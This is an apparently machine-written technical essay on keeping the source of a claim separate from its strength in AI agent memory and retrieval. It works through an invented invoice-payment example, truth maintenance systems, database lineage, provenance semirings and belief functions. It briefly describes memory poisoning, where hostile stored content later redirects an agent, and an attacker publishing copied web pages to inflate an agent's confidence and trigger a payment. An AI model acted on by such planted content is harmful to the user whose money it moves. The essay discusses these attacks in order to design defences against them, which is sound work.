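# Keeping the source of a belief apart from its strength in AI memory and retrieval

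## Provenance and degree of belief: two different records

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what has happened to it since. Credence, or degree of belief, is how strongly a person or system holds the claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An AI system that gathers claims from users, documents and the web can store both records, only one, or a single score that mixes them. The choice matters when a source turns out to be wrong, or when a false claim is stored without its doubtful origin and later retrieved as an accepted fact. Philosophers of probability argued over parts of this problem a century ago. It has become a practical problem because language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a passage continues, now base much of their output on material they look up or stored earlier.

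### Retrieval and memory

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question from documents it fetches when the question is asked. The operator first splits a collection of documents into passages. A separate model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar topics get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system does the same for the question, picks the passages with the closest lists, and adds their text to the language model's input. The language model writes an answer from that text, often with citations, but is not itself changed. The closeness score measures only whether a passage is on topic, so a passage full of errors can score as high as a correct one.

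An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. The model alone carries nothing from one session to the next, so a memory system writes selected items to a store, searches the store in later sessions and pastes what it finds into the model's input. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents record their evidence, lists where a write can originate: user input, retrieved documents, observations, tool outputs, feedback, the agent's own reflections and messages from other agents. Before storage, a language model usually rewrites this material into short facts, a step known as consolidation. A consolidated memory is therefore in the system's words, while a retrieved passage keeps its source's wording. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out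 that hostile content in memory can redirect an agent long after the agent encountered it, which security researchers call memory poisoning.

### One stored memory and what there is to know about it

Suppose an assistant handles invoices for a print shop that buys from Northfield Paper (the names are invented). The assistant reads on a website that Calder Group has reportedly bought Northfield, and its memory system stores one line, "Calder Group owns Northfield Paper."

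Dropping the word "reportedly" from a claim is a small case of laundering, which is any step, deliberate or not, that makes a claim from a weak source look as if it came from a stronger one or from none. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports the same loss in all five models it tested, along with wrong decisions later on.

The provenance of the line would include the web page, the date, the trade newsletter the page copied the story from, and the rewriting that removed the hedge. PROV-DM, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes such histories in terms of entities (the page, the stored line), activities (the fetching, the summarising) and agents (whoever was responsible). Wang and colleagues want each memory write to include its source type, time, author, supporting evidence, transformation, update history and confidence, which none of the other fields determines.

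Source reliability is how often a source is right on matters of a given kind. The newsletter may be right about nine in ten company sales but much less often about paper prices. This estimate is about the newsletter and doesn't depend on its claim about Calder. The channel is the route by which the content reached the system, here a web page. If the shop's owner had pasted the same article into the chat, the channel would have been the user, but the origin would still have been the newsletter. A system that then filed the claim under "told by the user" would have hidden that origin.

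Authority is what a stored item may be used to justify. The line about Calder might be enough to answer a question about who owns what, but not to send Northfield's next payment to Calder's bank account. Wang and colleagues set this limit tool by tool: a read-only search may run on untrusted web content, but sending an email, updating a database or running code may require the user's authorised intent, verified tool output or explicit approval.

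A claim with good provenance can still be false. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) describes a memory that keeps the original observations in an archive and uses identifiers to link every stored state to them. It proves that following the identifiers recovers exactly the recorded sources, and that this remains true after later additions and valid replacements. The proof holds whether or not the system's summaries are accurate, so the assistant could trace its line to the right page every time and still be wrong about Calder.

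Entries in a provenance record also vary in quality. Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of link: those the surrounding software logs as they happen, those a person or model infers afterwards, and those the agent declares, such as a citation it has written itself. They rate declared links the weakest, since a model can cite a passage it never used. They also distinguish influence from support, because a false memory can cause a payment without giving a good reason for it.

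### Five copies of one report

Suppose the assistant's credence in the sale was 0.2 before it read anything, and that each report is four times as likely to appear if the sale took place as if it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, is simplest to apply in odds. A credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. One report multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them 1 to 1, a credence of 0.5. A second, independent report makes them 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8.

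Two reports are independent when, once we know whether the claim is true, neither makes the other more likely. If the assistant finds the story on five websites that all copied it from the newsletter, and counts them as five independent reports, it multiplies the odds by 4 five times and gets 256 to 1, a credence of 0.996. The credence should still be 0.5, because once the newsletter had printed the story, the copies would appear whether or not Calder had bought anything. Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that agreement one could have predicted with certainty is no stronger evidence than one of the opinions alone.

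Real copying is seldom so mechanical. Coady's *When experts disagree* disputes the general principle, defended by Alvin Goldman, that opinions add nothing unless they are independent. The arithmetic is consistent with Coady's point. Suppose an editor reprints 90 percent of the newsletter's true stories but only 60 percent of its false ones, having thrown out some that looked wrong. A reprint then favours the claim by a further 1.5 to 1, which raises a degree of belief from 0.5 to 0.6, far less than a fresh report would. So a system needs to record both who copied whom and how much they checked. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, similarly argues that what to conclude when two experts disagree depends on how their evidence is related, including how much of it they share.

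The newsletter then withdraws the story and admits it had no basis for it. A system with provenance traces the five pages back to the newsletter, removes what they contributed and returns its credence to 0.2. If the newsletter had instead denied that the sale happened, that would count against the claim and push the credence below 0.2. The system can also look for payments and other memories that relied on the claim, which Wang and colleagues call selective invalidation.

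A system that kept only the credence of 0.996 can't correct it this way. If it removes one report at 4 to 1, the odds fall to 64 to 1 and the credence drops only to 0.985. To remove all five reports, it would need a record that five were counted. The same 0.996 might also have come from one entry in a company register that favoured the claim 1,024 to 1, in which case the newsletter's retraction should change nothing.

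Careful counting doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*, Skyrms considers a perfect reasoner who learns something by giving it probability one. All the possibilities in which it is false drop to zero, and their relative probabilities are lost. If what was learned later proves mistaken, the reasoner can't recover the earlier probabilities from the current ones. One of his remedies is to store every earlier assignment inside the new one, which preserves everything but takes up an enormous amount of space over time. Another is to leave a very small probability on whatever the reasoner has ruled out. With ordinary numbers, this preserves the old information for only a few rounds of learning.

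His remaining proposal is a diary. The system keeps its original probabilities and a list of everything it has learned, and computes a credence only when it needs one. It can then correct an error by deleting an entry. In the Calder case, the diary would hold the original probability of 0.2 and one newsletter report, with a note that five pages repeat it.

### The case for a single number

The argument for keeping only the credence is stronger than the retraction makes it look. A correct credence already accounts for the source, so provenance adds nothing to a single decision made now whose stakes depend only on whether the claim is true. Suppose an invoice arrives from Calder for paper that Northfield delivered. If Calder owns Northfield, paying today saves the shop a $50 late fee. If it doesn't, paying loses the shop $1,000. Paying is worthwhile only when the credence that Calder owns Northfield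 exceeds 1,000/1,050, or about 0.952. At 0.8, paying has an expected loss of $160, whether the 0.8 came from two newsletters, a bank or the owner's brother-in-law.

This depends on the words "correct" and "now". If the assistant counts the five copies as five reports, its credence passes 0.952 and it pays. The decision rule is sound, but the credence is wrong, and nobody can check it without knowing where it came from.

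Even a correct credence isn't enough to work out how to update when the evidence changes. Suppose the assistant holds the right credence, 0.5, and a sixth website carries the story. The credence should stay at 0.5 if the sixth is another copy, but rise to 0.8 if it is an independent report, and the assistant can't tell from the number alone which applies. Or suppose the owner learns that the newsletter prints company announcements without checking them, and now estimates that its reports favour a claim by only 1.5 to 1. The credence should fall from 0.5 to about 0.27. Every other credence that rested on the newsletter should also fall, by an amount that depends on how much the newsletter contributed to it, but an assistant that stored only the numbers has no way to find those credences.

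### Weight of evidence

Two credences can be equal and correct yet differ in how easily new evidence moves them. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3. If both then see ten more tosses, all heads, and estimate by plain frequency, Ahmed's estimate rises to 40/110, or about 0.36, and Beatrice's rises to 13/20, or 0.65.

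In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of favourable and unfavourable evidence, which fixes a probability, from the total amount of relevant evidence, which he called the weight of the argument. Relevant new evidence always adds weight, even when it lowers the probability. Peden (2018) notes that the phrase "weight of evidence" needs some care, because other writers use it for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and lawyers use it for the balance between guilt and innocence. The philosopher James Joyce, whose 2005 account Babic and colleagues take up, likewise separates which way the data point, and how decisively, from how much relevant information they contain.

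It is less clear how much this matters, and Keynes himself admitted that he was still unsure how much importance to give weight. If a bet closes this minute, Ahmed and Beatrice should stake the same amount because both have a degree of belief of 0.3, as the single-number argument holds. Weight matters when they can choose between acting now and looking further. Ten more tosses could easily change Beatrice's mind, so they are more useful to her than to Ahmed.

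An engineer might then propose storing two numbers, the credence and its weight. This works very well for coin tosses. Skyrms explains that the number of tosses and the number of heads are a sufficient statistic, a summary that gives exactly the same probabilities as the full record but takes a tiny fraction of the storage. In other subjects, two numbers work less well. The obvious substitute for weight is the spread of an estimate, but Keynes showed that it can mislead. If a quantity might be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 and new evidence rules out 6 and 7, the weight rises, but the spread may grow.

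Two numbers are still not a record of provenance. Suppose Ahmed and Beatrice pool their observations and record 33 heads in 110 tosses. If Beatrice then confesses that she made hers up, nobody can tell from those totals what to subtract. If her ten tosses turn out to have been among Ahmed's hundred, the total should have been 30 heads in 100. Babic and colleagues conclude that a group should combine its evidence, counting shared parts once, and then derive the credence. They concede that this gives no procedure for a forecaster who has two analysts' predictions but can't see the evidence behind them. An agent that reads web pages is often in the same position, so even with a careful record of origins, it may know that two pages could be related but not how closely.

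### Three designs

A system with a merged score folds its assessment of a claim's source into a single number when the claim arrives, and keeps only that number. This takes few resources, makes ranking easy, and suits claims that the system will use soon and never revisit. It handles retractions poorly, because the number doesn't show which source it was based on. Systems that store text without any score can also lose provenance. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which compares its own design with others, lists the product Mastra as retaining no provenance after its rewriting step.

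Separate storage with joint use keeps a belief's origins and strength as distinct records and combines them to answer a question. The diary is the purest example, since it computes every credence from the stored evidence. *Agent Zero Memory* attaches provenance and a confidence to each derived item, and either answers with citations and a confidence from 0 to 1 or abstains. This approach requires extra storage and work to keep the links intact through every rewrite. Few systems fully meet these requirements. All the memory systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed at least partly supported tracing writes and retrievals, but none fully handled conflicts or checked memories against their evidence.

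A system can store credence and provenance separately and also use them separately, with credence determining what it asserts and provenance determining what a memory may authorise. The assistant may then have a credence of 0.996 that Calder owns Northfield, and tell the owner so, but send Calder no money until the owner confirms the change. Under the single-number argument, the assistant should pay at once, because 0.996 exceeds the threshold of 0.952 and the delay costs $50. But the delay protects against someone who wants the payment and puts up five web pages to raise a badly computed credence, because those pages still wouldn't count as an instruction from the owner. Whether this protection is worth the cost depends on how often the system's credences are wrong in ways an outsider can cause.

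## Truth maintenance and database lineage: keeping the support for every belief

A system can act on a retraction only if it has recorded what each belief rests on. AI researchers built such records in the 1970s for programs that had to revise their conclusions during a search. Those programs stored the reasons for each belief but not its strength. Database researchers took up the same problem in the 2000s and stored both.

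### Doyle's record of reasons

A truth maintenance system works beside a problem solver, a separate program that draws conclusions. The problem solver reports each inference, and the truth maintenance system works out which conclusions still have support. Many later versions started from the design in Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). In that design, every statement is a node, which is "in" if it currently has support and "out" if it doesn't.

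*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes a simplified form of the structure. A justification consists of an inlist, an outlist and the node it supports. The justification makes that node "in" when every node on the inlist is "in" and every node on the outlist is "out".

The outlist lets a system hold a belief by default. The print shop's assistant could justify "Calder owns Northfield" with "the newsletter reported the sale" on the inlist and "the newsletter retracted its report" on the outlist. It could then use that belief to justify "Northfield's invoices will come from Calder". When the retraction arrives, its node comes in, the justification for ownership fails and the ownership node goes out. The expectation about invoices loses its only support and goes out as well. If an entry in the company register had also justified the ownership node, both beliefs would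 have stayed in. The system keeps the failed justification, so if the retraction turned out to be a hoax, it could restore both beliefs without repeating the reasoning.

Doyle's system also does not allow circular support. Suppose the assistant infers from the sale that Northfield will adopt Calder's letterhead, and later treats the expected letterhead as a reason to believe in the sale. After the newsletter's retraction, each belief would still support the other. The system marks both as out because neither has support from outside the pair. An agent that stores its own conclusions and reads them back later could easily create such circles.

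The software cannot interpret its nodes, so the problem solver has to mark which ones represent contradictions. When one of these becomes believed, a separate procedure traces the argument behind it and defeats one of the default assumptions in it. If the argument contains no defaults, the contradiction stays. Doyle complains that many accounts wrongly credit his system with keeping beliefs consistent, when its basic operations only keep them in line with the recorded reasons.

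This design uses provenance alone to decide whether a belief is "in". A belief based on a rumour is "in" just as much as one based on a company register, so the system can't rank them or decide that one is too weak to justify a payment.

### Labels that list assumptions

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time, and switching to a different set of assumptions means recomputing which statements hold. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed most of that work by giving each statement a label that lists the sets of assumptions from which it follows. The system can then tell whether a statement holds by checking whether the current assumptions include one of the sets in its label. Labels are minimal, so if assumption A is enough to derive a statement, the label lists {A} and leaves out the larger set {A, B}.

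De Kleer's example has two default assumptions, A and C. Statement b follows from A, d follows from C, and e follows from A and C together, so their labels are {A}, {C} and {A, C}. It then turns out that b and d can't both be true. In classical logic any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so a program that applied classical logic strictly would have to treat all its conclusions as worthless. De Kleer's system instead records {A, C} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't hold together, and deletes it from every label. This leaves e with an empty label, but b and d keep theirs and remain usable, each under its own assumption.

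This suits tasks that require considering several incompatible accounts at once. In LOCAL, a program for finding faults in electronic circuits, the assumptions are that individual components work. When predictions from the circuit diagram conflict with a measurement, the assumptions behind the conflict identify the suspect components. An agent with two contradictory web pages about Northfield could likewise keep what follows from each page without yet choosing between them. The drawback is that labels can become very long, because n assumptions have 2<sup>n</sup> possible subsets and a statement with many alternative derivations can have a very large number of minimal ones.

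### Certainty without origin

The rule-based expert systems of the same period had the opposite gap. Shortliffe and Buchanan developed certainty factors in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, a program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections, and the method became standard in systems built from if-then rules. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (posted online in 2016) explains how the method works and where it fails. An expert gives each rule a number between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion. When two pieces of evidence favour the same conclusion with factors x and y, the program combines them as x + y − xy. If a neighbour known for practical jokes phones to report a burglar alarm (0.5), and a more reliable neighbour then reports it too (0.9), the combined factor for the alarm is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95.

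The formula uses only the two numbers. Heckerman shows the consequence with an example about the Chernobyl disaster, which he credits to Max Henrion (1986). Radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths from fallout, which ought to raise belief substantially. A sensible listener who then learns that all three reports came from the same telephone interview lowers that belief again. The certainty-factor program computes the same value whether the reports are independent or share a source, 0.875 if each is given an illustrative factor of 0.5.

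This criticism is most often associated with Judea Pearl, whose 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* calls such rule systems "extensional" and has a section on their "semantic deficiencies". Heckerman credits him with separating two properties, detachment and locality, that logical rules have and uncertain rules lack. If two lines are parallel, we may conclude that they never meet, no matter how we learned that they are parallel (detachment) or what else we know (locality). The Chernobyl example breaks detachment because the effect of each report depends on where it came from.

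A burglar alarm example shows a different failure. The owner has a rule that an alarm strongly suggests a burglary, but an earthquake can also set it off, and he hears on the radio that there has been one. His belief that the alarm is ringing should go up and his belief in a burglary should go down, because the earthquake explains the ringing. A program that passes on only a higher number for the alarm will raise its belief in a burglary too. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries doesn't fix this, because the program would then lower its belief in a burglary after every earthquake, even if nobody had reported an alarm, which is a failure of locality.

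Heckerman proved that the combining formula follows exactly from Bayes' rule if the pieces of evidence are independent given that the conclusion is true, and also given that it is false. For example, a report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false has a certainty factor of 0.75. Two such reports combine to 0.9375, which is also the factor for a ratio of 16 to 1. But the program applies the formula to every pair of numbers, and has no place to record that the evidence behind a pair isn't independent. Heckerman's remedy is the belief network, a diagram showing which uncertain facts influence which others. If the interview has its own node in the diagram, the three news reports can add to the evidence only through that node. Belief networks give up much of the convenience that made certainty factors popular, which was that an expert could write one rule without thinking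 about the rest.

### Trio: confidence in one place, lineage in another

A conventional database either contains a record or doesn't. *Trio* (Widom, 2005) proposed a database that would manage data together with its accuracy and its lineage, the database term for provenance. Accuracy has three components: a value may be approximate, a record may have a confidence between 0 and 1 that it belongs in the table, and a table may have a coverage figure for how much of the full data it contains.

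Widom puts lineage in a separate table. Each entry gives a record's identifier, the type of derivation, the time, how the derivation was done (such as the text of a query or the name of a program) and the data that went into it. She considered attaching this information to the records themselves, but a separate table lets an operator keep lineage for only some data, and lets the lineage itself be uncertain, for instance about when a derivation took place. Trio was also meant never to overwrite data. An update would mark the old value as expired but leave it readable, so that someone could still trace a conclusion drawn in March to the March figures.

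Widom's running example is the Christmas Bird Count, in which tens of thousands of volunteers and professionals record the birds they see. A seasoned ornithologist's sightings may deserve more confidence than a beginner's, and analysts build many layers of summary on top of both. If the database stores confidence and lineage separately, an analyst can use both to find all results derived solely from high-confidence data. The system can also lower the confidence of one observer's sightings and recompute the summaries that used them. Widom describes doing the same for a faulty sensor. An assistant that stored only credences couldn't do this when its opinion of the newsletter changed.

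Lineage also shows when uncertain records depend on the same evidence. Suppose a sighting of a crow has a confidence of 0.6, and the database derives two records from it, "a crow visited the park" and "a member of the crow family visited the park", each with a confidence of 0.6. The chance that both are true is also 0.6, because both depend on a single sighting. Someone who sees only the two numbers might multiply them and get 0.36. *ULDBs* (Benjelloun, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2006), the paper that developed Trio's data model, gives this as a main reason for combining lineage with uncertainty, since lineage connects the uncertainty in a result to the uncertainty in the data behind it.

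In *Exploiting Lineage for Confidence Computation in Uncertain and Probabilistic Databases*, Das Sarma, Theobald and Widom (2008) went on to separate the calculation of confidence from the query. The database first finds the answers and their lineage, then computes confidences only for the answers that need them. This is close to Skyrms's diary, in which a reasoner stores what it has learned and works out a probability on demand. The group built a prototype, which Mutsuzaki, Theobald and colleagues describe in *Trio-One* as a layer on top of an ordinary database.

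Widom expected storage to be a minor constraint but thought that capturing and managing lineage could be complex and add substantial overhead, so Trio leaves lineage off unless an application enables it. For an ordinary query, known methods identify exactly which records produced a result. Trio treats an arbitrary program as a black box, so the lineage of its output may be only a list of the tables it read. A language model that condenses forty emails into one stored sentence is much more like such a program than like an ordinary query.

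### Provenance as a formula

A list of the sources that contributed to a result may not show whether the result would survive losing one of them. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives an example with three input records labelled p, r and s. A query over them returns several results, two of which have the same list of contributing inputs, r and s. However, the query can derive the first of these from r alone and the second from s alone. If someone stops trusting r, the first result loses its support, but the second can still be derived from s.

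Green and colleagues replace the list with a polynomial, an expression built by adding and multiplying the labels. Multiplication means that a derivation used both records together, and addition means that the records offer alternative derivations. The result that survives the loss of r has the polynomial 2s² + rs, because the query can derive it in two ways that use s twice and in one way that uses r and s. The other result has 2r² + rs. Deleting r removes every term that contains it, which leaves 2s² for the first result and nothing for the second.

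The same polynomial can be used for different calculations by changing what replaces its labels. Replacing the labels with true or false, addition with "or" and multiplication with "and" shows whether a result still has support. Replacing the labels with the number of copies of each input record gives the number of copies of the result. For example, if r = 5 and s = 1, the polynomial 2r² + rs gives 55 copies. Green and colleagues prove that this works for every set of annotations that obeys the laws of a commutative semiring, roughly the rules of school arithmetic without subtraction. A system can therefore store the provenance once, before anyone has decided how far to trust each source, and evaluate it later under different assumptions. In their 2007 slides, they say they wanted it for a system in which organisations share data and each sets its own conditions for whom to trust.

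### A claim with two derivations

In the print shop example, the assistant now has three new pieces of evidence. An extract from a newsletter article (a) reports that Calder Group has bought the paper merchant on Elm Road, a local directory (b) names that merchant as Northfield, and an unfamiliar web page (c) states directly that Calder bought Northfield. Suppose their probabilities of being accurate are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, independently of one another. Calder's ownership of Northfield follows from a and b together, or from c alone, so its polynomial is ab + c. De Kleer's label would contain the sets {a, b} and {c}.

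Replacing the letters with probabilities and doing ordinary arithmetic gives 0.72 + 0.5 = 1.22, which is no probability at all. The letters have to represent events, and the sum has to mean "at least one of these derivations holds". The derivation from a and b holds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and so fails with probability 0.28. The web page fails with probability 0.5. Both fail with probability 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14, which leaves a confidence of 0.86. (Strictly, this is the chance that the recorded evidence establishes the claim. Calder could have bought Northfield even if all three sources were wrong, so a full credence might be somewhat higher.)

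Suppose the web page disappears and its owner admits to having guessed. The assistant deletes c from the polynomial, which leaves ab and a confidence of 0.72. It could not have calculated the new confidence from 0.86 alone.

Suppose instead that the web page is a copy of the full newsletter article, which includes the merchant's name that the extract omitted. The page is then accurate exactly when the article is, so c is the same variable as a, and the polynomial becomes ab + a. The claim follows whenever a is true, even if the directory is wrong, so the confidence is 0.9. De Kleer's label also shrinks, from {a, b} and {a} to {a}.

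A system that merges scores will get this wrong even if it learns that the page's score should be the newsletter's 0.9. It combines 0.72 from one line of evidence with 0.9 from the other as if they were independent, which gives 1 − 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.972. The estimated chance of error falls from 10 percent to 2.8 percent because the system has counted the newsletter twice. The merged score is above the threshold of about 0.952 for paying the shop's invoice, so the system would pay when it should wait. If the newsletter later withdraws the article, the assistant that replaced c with a can immediately determine that it has no derivation left.

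### Why exact answers become too expensive

Three facts have only eight combinations of true and false, so a reader can check the 0.86 by hand, but thirty facts have more than a billion. If each fact occurs only once in the formula, as in ab + c, a program can compute the probability one piece at a time, multiplying as above. When the same fact occurs in many derivations, the pieces are no longer independent, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. Computing the probability exactly is as hard as counting all the combinations that make a logical formula true. Such problems are called #P-hard, and an efficient method for them would also solve every problem in the better-known class NP efficiently.

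Exact probabilities are harder to calculate when the sources depend on one another. *Lineage processing over correlated probabilistic databases* finds that even for the easy formulas, in which each fact occurs once, the calculation becomes #P-complete when the facts are only lightly correlated, as in a sequence where each record depends on the one before. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to use provenance to handle copying, because copied sources are correlated.

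The result is about the worst case, and an agent's memory may seldom come near it. A stored claim with two or three derivations is quick to evaluate. For larger formulas, a system can repeatedly draw the facts at random according to their probabilities and check whether the claim follows. Ten thousand draws give an estimate with a standard error of at most 0.005, which is much smaller than the doubt about whether the newsletter deserved 0.9. When the exact credence is intractable, the system can approximate it but should still keep the formula, because deleting c from it and seeing what is left takes very little computation.

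### Harman's case against keeping reasons

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people don't keep track of their reasons and shouldn't try to. He rejected what he called the foundations theory, on which a person should give up a belief after losing the justification for it. He defended the coherence theory, on which a person may keep a belief as long as it fits with their other beliefs, wherever it came from. Doyle reports the evidence Harman relied on: in experiments, people rarely remember why they believe something, and often go on believing it after its original basis has been completely destroyed. If people had to drop every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would have very few left. Harman had a similar objection to degrees of belief. Updating them properly would require prior probabilities for far more combinations of claims than anyone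 could remember.

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher who helped create the leading formal theory of belief revision, calls it "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" in the passage Doyle quotes, and thinks the effort far outweighs the benefits. He reasons that justifications are seldom withdrawn, so most beliefs would stay justified even if nobody checked.

His theory ranks statements by how reluctantly a person would give them up, and he also showed that such a ranking can contain information about reasons. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat when it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If they stop believing that it is raining, whether they should still believe that Oscar is wearing his hat depends on how they rank two compound statements. If "it is raining or Oscar has no hat on" ranks above "it is raining or Oscar has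 his hat on", then the rain was their only reason for the belief about the hat, and they should give up that belief too. If the ranking is reversed, they should keep it. So a detailed enough record of strengths can partly replace a record of reasons.

However, this takes a great many strengths, because the ranking has to cover compounds of claims as well as the claims themselves. In the representation Doyle examines, its size is generally exponential in the number of basic beliefs. A single credence per stored memory doesn't provide such a ranking. Gärdenfors also conceded that the definition of a reason he was using allows circular reasons, which Doyle's system was built to exclude. Doyle adds that if a ranking captures everything in the reasons, updating it must take roughly as much work as updating the reasons.

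Doyle also replies that the psychological findings describe human memory, whose limits a program need not share. He points out that Gärdenfors offered no calculation of how much computing the updates would take. Where justifications have no outlists, updating them after a change takes time at worst proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and usually much less. With outlists, the typical system may need exponential time. Doyle also shows how to build Harman's conservatism into his own system by giving each new belief an extra justification that holds unless somebody has directly challenged the belief. The belief then survives the loss of its original grounds. A system can also record reasons without always following them. In 1990, Doyle and Michael Wellman had described one that consults its recorded reasons only when that seems worth the effort.

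The storage part of Harman's argument carries little weight for a computer, since a kilobyte of provenance for each of a million memories takes up only about a gigabyte. His principle that one may go on accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to" is even a reason to keep the record. A retraction is such a special reason, but a system can tell that it counts against a particular belief only if it has a record that the belief depended on the retracted source.

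Other problems remain. Somebody or something still has to record the reasons, which was Widom's worry. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so any provenance it has to read leaves less room for evidence. Gärdenfors claimed that justifications are seldom withdrawn, which may be true of a person's beliefs about geography but not of an assistant's beliefs about somebody's calendar.

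### MemShift: noticing a change and repairing the damage

*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such records matter for current language models. It tested memories whose items a model had derived from a person's emails, calendar, contacts and other records. A typical item is "my important contacts are Ana, Ben and Chloé", where the person has defined an important contact as someone with at least a given number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The researchers generated a year in the life of each of 20 invented people, with 48 derived items per person, and then revised some records, deleted some, or altered half of the definitions. Because they had fixed the correct values before writing any text, they could tell whether an item had not been updated after a change or had been updated to the wrong value.

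For this they built a memory with two switches. One turns on a key for each item, a small provenance record that marks the item as out of date when one of its inputs changes. The other sets whether the language model or an exact calculation repairs the item. The memory's accuracy on changed items is (1 − m)r + ma, where m is the share of changed items it misses, r is the share of its repairs that are right, and a is the share of missed items it still answers correctly. Detecting every change instead of none therefore raises this accuracy by r − a.

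With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, adding a key could fail to improve accuracy. After a definition changed, the memory without a key gave the right answer 7.5 percent of the time on items such as the important contacts. The memory with a key detected nearly every change and had the model derive the item again, but was right only 6.7 percent of the time. When the exact calculation did the repairs, the key raised accuracy from 61.8 to 100 percent. Accuracy without the key reached 61.8 percent because new records keep arriving and prompt a fresh calculation. None of the four open models tested ever correctly repaired more than a quarter of the changed items of this kind.

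This partly supports Gärdenfors, in a way he couldn't have foreseen, because a record of sources helped little when the reasoner was too weak to use it. But after deletions, which often require only withdrawing a claim, the key raised the same small model's accuracy over all changed items from 9.0 to 58.2 percent. The key alone also helped stronger models. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 derived the items that depend on definitions, it added between 30 and 39 percentage points on those items. Sonnet repaired 91.8 percent of them correctly when given every relevant record, against 50 percent when given only a selection, but reading every relevant record could take more than 44,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for a single repair. Having the small model write a short program for each definition, and running the program on the records, also closed much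 of the gap.

What goes into the key matters as much as having one. Xu and colleagues tried building keys from the records the model cited when it wrote each item, as many people would when designing provenance for an AI memory. These keys missed 16.9 percent of the changed items after revisions and 32.4 percent after changes of definition, mostly because of records that became relevant after the item was written. If Dana has enough meetings next month to count as an important contact, the list of Ana, Ben and Chloé will be out of date, but the records about them won't have changed. The list depended on nobody else qualifying, and a citation can't point to something absent. Doyle's outlist was designed to handle this kind of dependence, but somebody has to name in advance what must stay out. Keys that covered whole sources, such as the entire calendar, missed almost no changes, but they also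 marked at least 99 percent of the unchanged items as out of date, so the system was in effect rebuilding the memory at every check.

A system can also avoid the problem by storing no conclusions and searching the surviving records each time a question is asked. After deletions, a plain keyword search of this kind was right on 71.3 percent of the changed items, better than the small model's memory with a key. On unchanged items, it was right on only 64.8 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for that memory.

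Provenance can disappear when a memory moves from one product to another. Xu and colleagues exported a memory and loaded it into a second implementation. The imported memory performed exactly as before when its keys were included, but without them it held the same statements and detected none of the later changes.

The invented people and one-sentence definitions make exact scoring possible, but real records are messier and real definitions are vaguer. MemShift reports noticing and repairing separately, but its accuracy figure counts only right answers, so a memory that notices a change and then computes a wrong value scores no better on accuracy than one that keeps returning an outdated value. Another option is to keep a separate credence beside each item. An assistant could then lower it as soon as the source changed and tell its user that the list of important contacts may be out of date.

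## Discounting a report by its source: evidence theory and Bayesian models

When an assistant begins to doubt a source, how far it should lower its credence depends on the kind of doubt. A source that has no idea whether Calder bought Northfield gives no reason to believe or disbelieve in the sale. A single credence can't distinguish this lack of evidence from strong evidence on both sides. In 1976 the mathematician Glenn Shafer, building on work by Arthur Dempster, published a theory that represents the two cases differently. Subjective logic and Bayesian models of testimony handle the same problem in other ways.

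### Belief functions

In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) explains the theory using the example of a friend, Betty, whom he considers reliable with probability 0.9. She tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. If she is reliable, a limb fell, but one may have fallen even if she is unreliable. Her report therefore supports the claim to degree 0.9 and its denial to degree 0, and the remaining 0.1 supports neither.

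A belief function divides a total of 1 among sets of possibilities. The belief in a claim is the sum of the shares assigned to sets whose possibilities all make the claim true. An assistant that has heard nothing about the sale assigns the whole 1 to the set "Calder owns Northfield or it doesn't", so its belief in each possibility is 0. With strong, evenly balanced evidence, it might assign nearly 0.5 to each.

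*Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies* (Denœux, 2007) describes Shafer's rule for discounting a report. The rule multiplies every share by 1 − α, where α is the doubt about the source on a scale from 0 to 1, and then adds α to the uncommitted share. Suppose a web article, taken at face value, would give the sale a support of 0.9, and the assistant's doubt about the website is 0.3. The support falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the uncommitted share rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37. The support for "Calder did not buy Northfield" stays at 0, because doubt about the website is not evidence against the sale.

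The assistant needs a single probability to decide whether to pay Calder's invoice. One method that Denœux describes divides the uncommitted share equally among the possibilities, which gives 0.63 + 0.185 = 0.815. That is below the payment threshold of about 0.952, so the assistant waits.

### One report or two

When two reports support the same claim, Dempster's rule of combination multiplies their uncommitted shares. Two reports like the one above leave 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.137 uncommitted, so support rises to 0.863. A third report raises support to 0.949 and the probability used for decisions to 0.975, which is enough to pay.

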